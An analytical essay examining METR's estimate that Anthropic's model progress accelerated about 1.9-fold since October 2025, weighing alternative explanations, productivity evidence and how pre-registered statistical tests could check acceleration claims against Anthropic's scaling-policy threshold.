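METR's most concrete result is that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, a year brings about as much progress as 23 months did previously.

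METR also judges more broadly that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is METR's subjective estimate, though thezvi labels it a confidence interval. It is wider than the index's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is sensible because a statistical interval can't account for every possible flaw in the index. The index's interval is also too narrow if METR chose October 2025 because scores seemed to rise from then on, for the reasons given in the discussion of break dates.

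The report gives two reasons the result could be too high. The speed-up may apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to "messy" ones (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% higher than the measured one, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5.

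Anthropic's published estimates were lower than METR's but rose during the autumn. According to thezvi, the system card (the technical document accompanying a model) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR said its figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

Anthropic's risk report in August was more cautious. It said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company still rated the risks from automated research as "low", but was less confident in that rating because models had nearly reached the top scores on its best tests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and found that the public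 one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR (2026) had already criticized the previous risk report, from February, finding that May that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could fully automate research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

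Anthropic's August statement compares research with AI to the same research without it. The AECI ratio compares Anthropic now with Anthropic in the past, so it also includes the effects of everything else that changed. A company can therefore truthfully say that AI has not doubled its speed, even if its speed has doubled through AI and other changes combined.

### A check against public scores

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's index. Claude 3 Opus set a record of 126.5 points in March 2024. GPT-5 Pro set a new record of about 150.3 in early October 2025, so Anthropic's best model at that date scored no higher. Anthropic had therefore gained at most 23.8 points in 19 months, or 15 points a year. Claude Fable 5 then took the record in June 2026, scoring 12.2 points more than GPT-5 Pro. Anthropic therefore gained at least 12.2 points in those eight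 months, or at least 18 points a year.

These limits imply a speed-up of at least 1.2-fold. If Anthropic's best model in October 2025 was 2 points behind GPT-5 Pro, the earlier rate falls to about 14 points a year and the later rate rises to about 21, a speed-up of about 1.5-fold.

However, the calculation depends on very few models. If Epoch AI's score for Claude Fable 5 is 2 points too high, the minimum speed-up almost disappears. The check supports METR's finding about the direction of the change but provides little evidence about its size.

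### One jump at Mythos?

Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, was so far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models that it alone might account for much of the change. A post by Forecasting AI Futures describes the size of the jump in its title, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. If those eight months are measured at the old pace, Mythos was about six months ahead of the old trend.

The post speculates that training took about 10^27 operations, which is roughly what the industry's long-run trend predicts. This seems right, because extending Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 at 4.5-fold growth a year gives about 1.5 × 10^27 by the spring of 2026. But the model could still have used more compute than Anthropic's own trend would predict. According to leaked information, it belongs to a new tier, called Capybara, of models larger than Opus. If it did use more compute than that trend predicts,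 the jump might be temporary, with later models returning to a slower pace.

The jump may also look larger on Anthropic's own index than elsewhere. Forecasting AI Futures suggests that Anthropic may optimize its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a graph by Ramez Naam in which Mythos is not far off the ECI trend.

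METR had seen Anthropic's compute figures, which outside commentators had not, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. A bigger model may still have produced a one-off gain while compute grew at its usual rate.

In a year of data, a one-time jump can easily look like a lasting change in slope. Suppose Anthropic's models were spread evenly over the year and kept improving at the old pace, except for one jump halfway through. If that jump equaled six months of progress at the old pace, an analyst who fits a steeper line from October 2025 would report a speed-up by a factor of about 1.6. A jump of a little under ten months would give a factor of 1.9.

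To tell the two apart, we have to look at what happened after Mythos. In the six months from spring to October, a return to the old pace would bring six months of progress, while a steady pace 1.9 times as fast would bring about eleven. Anthropic released some models in that period, but METR also had scores for three that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October.

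These internal models are why thezvi rejects a single jump. The fitted speed-up is also some evidence against one, because it rose from about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to 1.9 when METR added the newest models. In the single-jump example, it would be almost the same whether the data ended in July or October. The rise is small compared with the interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it favors a lasting change without proving one.

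A fair comparison also needs the same kind of date for every model. Anthropic's staff can use a model before its release, and the company's chart of code output marks internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release. If the fit used release dates for older models and end-of-training dates for the newest ones, the trend would look steeper even if research speed had not changed, just as it does when release delays shrink.

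### Did each lab double its pace once?

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that each laboratory has doubled its pace once and that Anthropic did so later than the others. The sizes of the known changes fit this idea well, since Epoch AI found that industry-wide progress sped up by 90% in April 2024 and METR found that Anthropic's sped up by 90% in October 2025. On this view, METR measured a change the industry had already been through, and Anthropic's progress should now continue steadily at its new pace.

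A strong version of this argument, in which Anthropic stayed at the industry's old pace until October 2025, looks unlikely. Anthropic held Epoch AI's record in March 2024. If it had then gained only 8 points a year, its best model would have been about 11 points behind GPT-5 Pro by October 2025, or almost nine months behind at the industry's newer pace. Anthropic probably couldn't have closed such a gap in a month or two, yet by then Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured. However, time horizons mostly measure software work, at which Anthropic's models may be unusually good.

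The timing also doesn't fit well with training models to reason as the cause. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. Anthropic may have expanded that kind of training later than its competitors, but confirming this would require its internal data.

METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually low. They disagree mainly about the following year, when METR thinks AI became the main cause.

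If each lab doubled its pace once, AI could still be the cause, because labs could have started relying on coding agents at different times. But if every lab then stayed on a straight line, that would be evidence against compounding, and the labs that doubled first would provide the best evidence. If they all doubled at about the same score, the doubling might be an artifact of the index.

Combined revenue figures can mislead because the total can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it grew. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold a year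 and Anthropic tenfold, the total grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic has a fifth of the revenue and 8-fold when it has about 70%.

METR's study avoids this problem because it follows a single company, but for the same reason it can't show whether the industry has sped up. If OpenAI and Google had similar help from AI but showed no new acceleration, that would weaken the case that AI caused the acceleration at Anthropic.

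### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration, and Infobae reports METR's estimate as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. At 80%, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, from 1 to 1.9. Without AI, the company would be working at 1.18 times its old pace, so AI would make it roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be (1.9 / 1.18). That is below 2, so METR's estimate doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed.

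Ruling out faster growth in training compute does not show that AI was the cause. Anthropic could also have hired more researchers, run more experiments, found better data or had a few unusually good ideas. METR had data on several of these, but the public can't see how it weighed them.

The most striking but least reliable public evidence comes from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. People using the company's most capable internal model in October said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

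Earlier claims drew similar doubts. *wunan's shortform* discusses an older Anthropic system card in which the heaviest users reported being 2 times as productive as normal at the median and over 3 times on average. wunan didn't believe this, citing an experiment in which METR found that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In its May review, METR criticized the staff survey in the February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

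Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what that would mean. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Staff who report a fourfold gain may be thinking only of the tasks they give to AI, some of which they would never have done without it.

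If the reports were accurate, they would also imply that productivity had little effect on progress. Suppose the company's pace is proportional to staff productivity raised to some power. If productivity rose 12-fold and the pace rose only 1.9-fold, that power would be at most about 0.26, its value if productivity explained the whole speed-up. A limited supply of chips for experiments could explain such a weak effect, but it is at least as likely that the staff overestimated their gains.

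Code output is a less subjective measure, but it is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure is still informative. If each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output. A simple version shows why. Let code account for a third of research in the sense that

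research output = code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3)

If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output when other work stays the same. If instead every project needs a fixed amount of code, eight times as much code means eight times as many projects.

The assumption about quality matters most. If half of the new lines add nothing, useful code has risen only fourfold, and output in the first model rises by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2. AI also makes code so easy to produce that researchers may write a lot of it for experiments they would once have skipped. Kwa presents the conclusion as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with. Even doubling researchers' output might not double the company's pace, because of the limits on experiments.

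METR says its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. The public evidence supports that modest claim, but it is also consistent with a speedup of 1.3-fold or even less, so the estimate of 80% must rest mostly on material that Anthropic redacted.

METR says that other causes were important in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If the pace has been steady at about 1.9 since October 2025, the other causes must have faded as AI became more helpful. If they didn't fade, the pace must have risen during the year, for example from 1.5 in the first half to 2.3 in the second. The average would be 1.9 in both cases, but Anthropic would still be accelerating only if the pace had risen.

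### Will the speed-up compound?

For the speed-up to compound, each improvement in the models has to make the next one come faster. If AI doubles a lab's speed but then adds no further speed, the result is only a slope break, like the weak loop with p = 0.5. The two cases would differ greatly within a year. The table assumes that in the year to October 2026, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 23 months at its old pace.

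| What happens after October 2026 | Pace in the following year | Months of progress between October 2025 and October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos was a one-off jump and the old pace returns | 1 | 35 |
| The faster pace continues | 1.9 | 46 |
| The pace rises by the same factor again | 3.6 | 66 |

METR considers further acceleration a significant risk. It saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. Finding no limit is also weaker evidence of acceleration than measuring a rise in the growth rate, because continued progress is compatible with all three rows of the table.

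The loop also depends on how staff use AI. METR learned that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, not by working on its own, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, but the pace could "by default, accelerate further". As long as people choose the experiments and judge the results, the time they have limits how much research can speed up as models improve. If AI took over those tasks too, that limit would disappear and p could rise.

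METR found one pace of growth before October 2025 and a faster one after it. A power law with a constant p above 1 doesn't fit this pattern, because growth would have sped up gradually over the whole period. The loop may have only just become strong enough to notice, because earlier models were too weak to help much with research. It is equally possible that something else sped Anthropic up once.

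Some forecasts assume that the loop will strengthen. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI leads. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Both forecasts extend short trends far beyond the data, and the share of work that is automated doesn't by itself determine how fast the models improve. If AI takes over 90% of a job and people still do the rest at their old speed, the whole job gets done at most ten times as fast.

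The METR findings surprised people who had thought carefully about this. According to thezvi, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Their surprise is a good reason to take a strengthening loop more seriously, but it doesn't help much in estimating p.

Evidence from day-to-day research could show whether the gains extend beyond tasks that a computer can grade. Naam compares benchmark trends with real work at OpenAI and Google but uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Judging research ideas and choosing experiments resemble messy real work more than benchmark tasks, so AI could be speeding up its own development only slightly even if AECI scores were rising quickly.

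On the day METR published its findings, McCandlish said Anthropic planned to release its own analysis "in the coming weeks". It would cover the speed of progress inside the company and how Anthropic stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it must take as its models improve. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed that policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's average pace over the year since October 2025 could support her view without showing that the loop compounds. To show compounding, Anthropic would have to show that its pace was higher at the end of that year than at the beginning.

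## How should a claim of acceleration be tested?

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9-fold depends on choices made in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable-looking choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's own earlier figures were even more sensitive to such choices. When the company fitted two lines to its index in spring 2026, placing the break between them at Claude Opus 4.5 gave a speed-up of 1.9, while placing it at the next version, Opus 4.6, gave 4.3.

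METR was right to publish the range, but readers can't tell which figure to believe. Making these choices before the data exist means the test produces a single result.

### Six choices to make in advance

1. Choose one measure, and state the scale on which steady progress is a straight line. For the ECI this is the score itself, and for time horizons it has been the logarithm. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated METR's horizons for 26 models without assuming that every doubling of task length is equally hard, and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. (The reanalysis described earlier had found equal difficulty per doubling.) A steadily improving series would seem to speed up on entering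 that range and slow down on leaving it. The test must also stick to one index. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with so few links to Epoch AI's data that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

2. Decide which models count. Counting only record-setters biases the trend, so the rule should cover every model of a stated size, and only the final version of each. In METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, takes these to be different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, counting both versions gives one success double weight. Dates need a rule too, preferably the end of training for every model. If older models carry release dates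 three months later than that and the newest don't, the newest will sit almost 4 points above a line that rises 15 points a year.

3. Write down the steady-growth forecast, including its spread. This means a starting level, a slope, the error of that slope, the scatter of individual models and the size of lasting shocks.

4. Name the rivals and give each one numbers for the coming year. Otherwise supporters of a level jump, a slope break and a continuous rise can all claim the same result.

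5. Set the false alarm rate and the dates on which anyone may inspect the result.

6. Score all the forecasts on models that did not exist when the forecasters made them. The score should be a "proper" one, which means that forecasters do best by stating the probabilities they really believe. Fithian used such rules, with cross-validation, to compare estimates of time horizons. Suppose steady growth predicts a gain of 14.5 points for a model finished in midsummer, a rival predicts 27, and both use a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3. If the model gains 22 points, the rival gave that result almost six times as much probability.

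### How long would we have to wait?

As before, the slope of a line through n models with scatter σ over T years has a standard error of about σ√(12/n)/T. With k releases a year, n is kT, so

standard error of the new slope ≈ σ√(12/k) / T^1.5

For an 80% chance of detecting a rise at the usual 5% level, the rise has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The significance threshold accounts for 1.96 of these. The other 0.84 is needed because a rise exactly at the threshold would pass only half the time. Solving for T gives

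T ≈ (2.8 × σ√(12/k) / rise)^(2/3)

The table uses illustrative scatter values of 1.5 and 3 ECI points. A rise of 14 points a year would be twice the recent pace of the industry's best models.

| Rise in points per year | 8 releases a year, scatter 1.5 | 16 releases a year, scatter 1.5 | 8 releases a year, scatter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| 8 | 9 months | 7 months | 14 months |
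| 4 | 14 months | 11 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 23 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Doubling the number of releases shortens the wait by only a fifth. A scatter of 1.5 points may also be too low. Epoch AI puts Gemini 3 Pro between 151.5 and 158.4, and if that is a 90% interval, like the one for GPT-4, the measurement error alone is about 2.1 points. But some of that error affects all models equally, so it does not affect the slope.

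The formula requires the earlier slope, which we don't know for Anthropic. Its old pace was about 15 points a year on its own index, so multiplying by METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 gives a present pace of 23 to 43 points a year.

It also assumes a known break date. If the analyst has to search for the date, Andrews's threshold suggests that detecting a rise of 4 points would take roughly 17 months instead of 14. A test registered in advance avoids this delay because it starts on a fixed day.

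The most doubtful assumption is that the errors are independent. If each year brings a lasting shock of typically 3 points, the error of the slope over T years is at least 3/√T, no matter how many models are released. Detecting a 4-point rise in the slope would then take more than four years.

The formula allows the new line to start at any height. Forcing it to start where the old line ended would halve the error and cut the 14 months to nine, but a jump in level would then look like a steeper slope.

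Checking after every release would raise the false alarm rate, which sequential testing is designed to control. In one method, the analyst fixes a total false alarm rate and divides it among the inspections. A total of 2.5%, for example, could be split into 0.5% for an inspection after six months and 2% for one after twelve. The estimated pace would then have to exceed steady growth by 2.6 standard errors at the first inspection but only 2.1 at the second, and the chance of a false alarm at either could not exceed 2.5%. Another method allows a check after every model. The analyst multiplies the probability ratios for successive models, such as the six to one above, and updates both forecasts each time. If the steady-growth forecast is correct, the product has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40, however often the analyst checks. The disadvantage is that detecting a real acceleration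 usually takes more data than it would with a single test on a fixed date.

### Evidence that one curve can't provide

Analysing several labs together would provide more data. With three labs at eight releases each, the time needed to detect a rise of 4 points would fall from 14 months to about 10, if the labs' errors were independent. More importantly, the dates of each lab's break would help to identify the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that the industry's speed-up in 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's own break is visible in late 2025 even in the public ECI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's break to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. If agents caused Anthropic's break, OpenAI should soon show a second one, because it also has capable agents. If Anthropic was just late to large-scale reinforcement learning, there is no reason to expect a second break at OpenAI.

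Tests that developers have never seen could help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that other developers tune their models more to benchmarks. If tuning is the reason, the other developers' scores should drop more than Anthropic's on private tasks. Such tasks are becoming harder to write, and METR's November update says in its title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

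Comparisons at fixed compute would show whether methods are improving faster. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI recently published a related series showing how the perplexity of its models after pretraining has fallen over time. OpenAI proposed this as a measure of the industry's pace and asked other labs to publish their own. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has when predicting the next piece of text. It is hard to inflate with benchmark tuning, but it also falls when a company uses more compute, and it doesn't reflect anything done after pretraining.

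To find out whether AI is the cause, we also need to know how much of the research it does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which a company could calculate from records it already keeps.

| Metric | Sign of more automation | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Use of compute | A larger share goes to running models inside the company | Weak customer demand, more efficient methods |
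| Compute costs as a share of research spending | The share rises | Larger training runs, higher chip prices |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Funding, hiring conditions |
| Researchers' time | Less goes to coding, and more to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Actions AI may take without approval | The list grows | Written rules that differ from practice |
| Staff surveys | Reported gains grow | Novelty, changing expectations |

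The metrics can also mislead. Headcount might rise until automation is nearly complete, because AI makes each remaining researcher more valuable. Chan and colleagues warn that many of the metrics lag behind events and may be only loosely related to the pace of progress. A company could automate almost everything and still have to wait for people to choose the research direction. Automating that last step might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. The metrics are therefore more useful for explaining a measured speed-up than for detecting one.

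Companies might also understate automation for fear of regulation, so an outsider should check the figures. METR has seen several of these figures at Anthropic and, according to the list thezvi quotes, also saw "forecasts of a future model's metrics". If Anthropic already makes such forecasts, it could leave a sealed copy with METR, to be opened when the model is finished. This would take little extra work and reveal nothing before then.

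One way to test for acceleration without a lab's cooperation is to track the price of computing power. Todd points out that if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, this price should rise, because each chip can do more valuable work. But growing customer demand would also raise it.

### A registration for 2027

Suppose someone claims that Anthropic's progress will keep accelerating in 2027. The current pace on Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year. The table gives four forecasts.

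| Forecast | Pace in first half of 2027 | Pace in second half | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump at Mythos, then the old pace | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Level jump at Mythos, then 1.63 times the old pace | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Slope break, with the present pace continuing | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Continuous rise, by a factor of 1.9 every year | 54 | 75 | 65 |

The second row uses a fit by dprkay, who expected both a jump and a moderate acceleration from using Mythos inside the company. That fit differs from a plain slope break by only 4 points a year, so a year of data probably couldn't separate the two. The continuous rise differs enough from the others to test.

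| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anthropic's pace keeps rising by a factor of 1.9 a year through 2027 |
| Measure | AECI points on a linear scale. New benchmarks enter only after 20 older models have taken them |
| Models | The final version of every model in Anthropic's two largest size classes that finishes training in 2027, released or not |
| Steady-growth forecast | 29 points a year, with a standard error of 5 points on that pace and a scatter of 2 points per model |
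| Inspections | 1 July 2027 (false alarm rate 0.5%) and 1 January 2028 (2%) |
| Supports the claim | A fitted pace above 51 points a year in July, or above 40 in January. The January figure must stay above 40 after the analyst allows for one level jump |
| Counts against the claim | A January pace of 40 or less |
| Counts against AI as the cause | No matching gain at fixed compute, or an equal speed-up at labs that automated much less |
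| No result | Fewer than six models |

With eight models in the year, the test would detect a pace of 42 points a year about 80% of the time, before any allowance for a jump. The allowance is necessary because one model's chance success can distort the fitted pace. A lasting jump of 8 points in midsummer, about the size of Mythos's lead over the old trend, would add 12 points a year to the fitted pace, so a steady pace of 29 would appear to be above 40.

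If the claim passed, the trend could still have had a second slope break instead of a continuous rise. Under a continuous rise, the pace would be 21 points a year higher in the second half than in the first, but the error on that difference is about 10, so the shape would remain uncertain until 2028. A pace of 35 points a year would rule out the registered rise but not a much slower one.

The registration also depends on scores that only Anthropic can produce. METR's staff inside the company could confirm that Anthropic had left no models out, and Epoch AI could repeat the calculation on public models.

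### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the best-known published criterion for acceleration. In the July 2026 version, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires that Anthropic observe or expect overall capabilities to progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, so that further acceleration seems likely.

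Doubling the rate means making two years of baseline progress in one. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, or 9-fold together, so doubling the rate gives 81-fold growth (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. A 2025 version of the policy put the baseline at about 35-fold a year and the threshold at roughly 1,000-fold. Readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of either progress in capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) explained in an April 2026 note that it means progress in capabilities.

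This defines "double" clearly, but it isn't yet a test because the policy doesn't specify an index, spread, false alarm rate or inspection date. It also doesn't specify when AI's contribution became "significant", which determines the baseline. If the baseline is Anthropic's old pace of about 15 points a year, the threshold is between 30 and 31, just above the present estimate of 29. The waiting-time formula implies that telling those two rates apart would take more than two years, even under ideal conditions.

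Anthropic has already had this difficulty. Its public risk report in August put AI's speed-up below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The registration and the threshold could also lead to opposite conclusions, because the registration compares 2027 with the year before and the threshold compares it with progress without AI. At 35 points a year, Anthropic would have more than doubled its old pace, but the claim of continued acceleration would still have failed.

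A safety threshold should also tolerate more false alarms than a research finding, because acting too late could be much worse for Anthropic than losing some time and money by taking precautions too early. The word "plausible" in the policy is therefore reasonable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also calls it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

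Anthropic could make the criterion testable by replacing "plausible" with a probability threshold. If we treat METR's interval as a probability distribution, the chance that Anthropic's pace has at least doubled is a little over one in three. That would already trigger precautions under a one-in-four threshold, as long as automation was also a plausible cause, but not under a 95% threshold.
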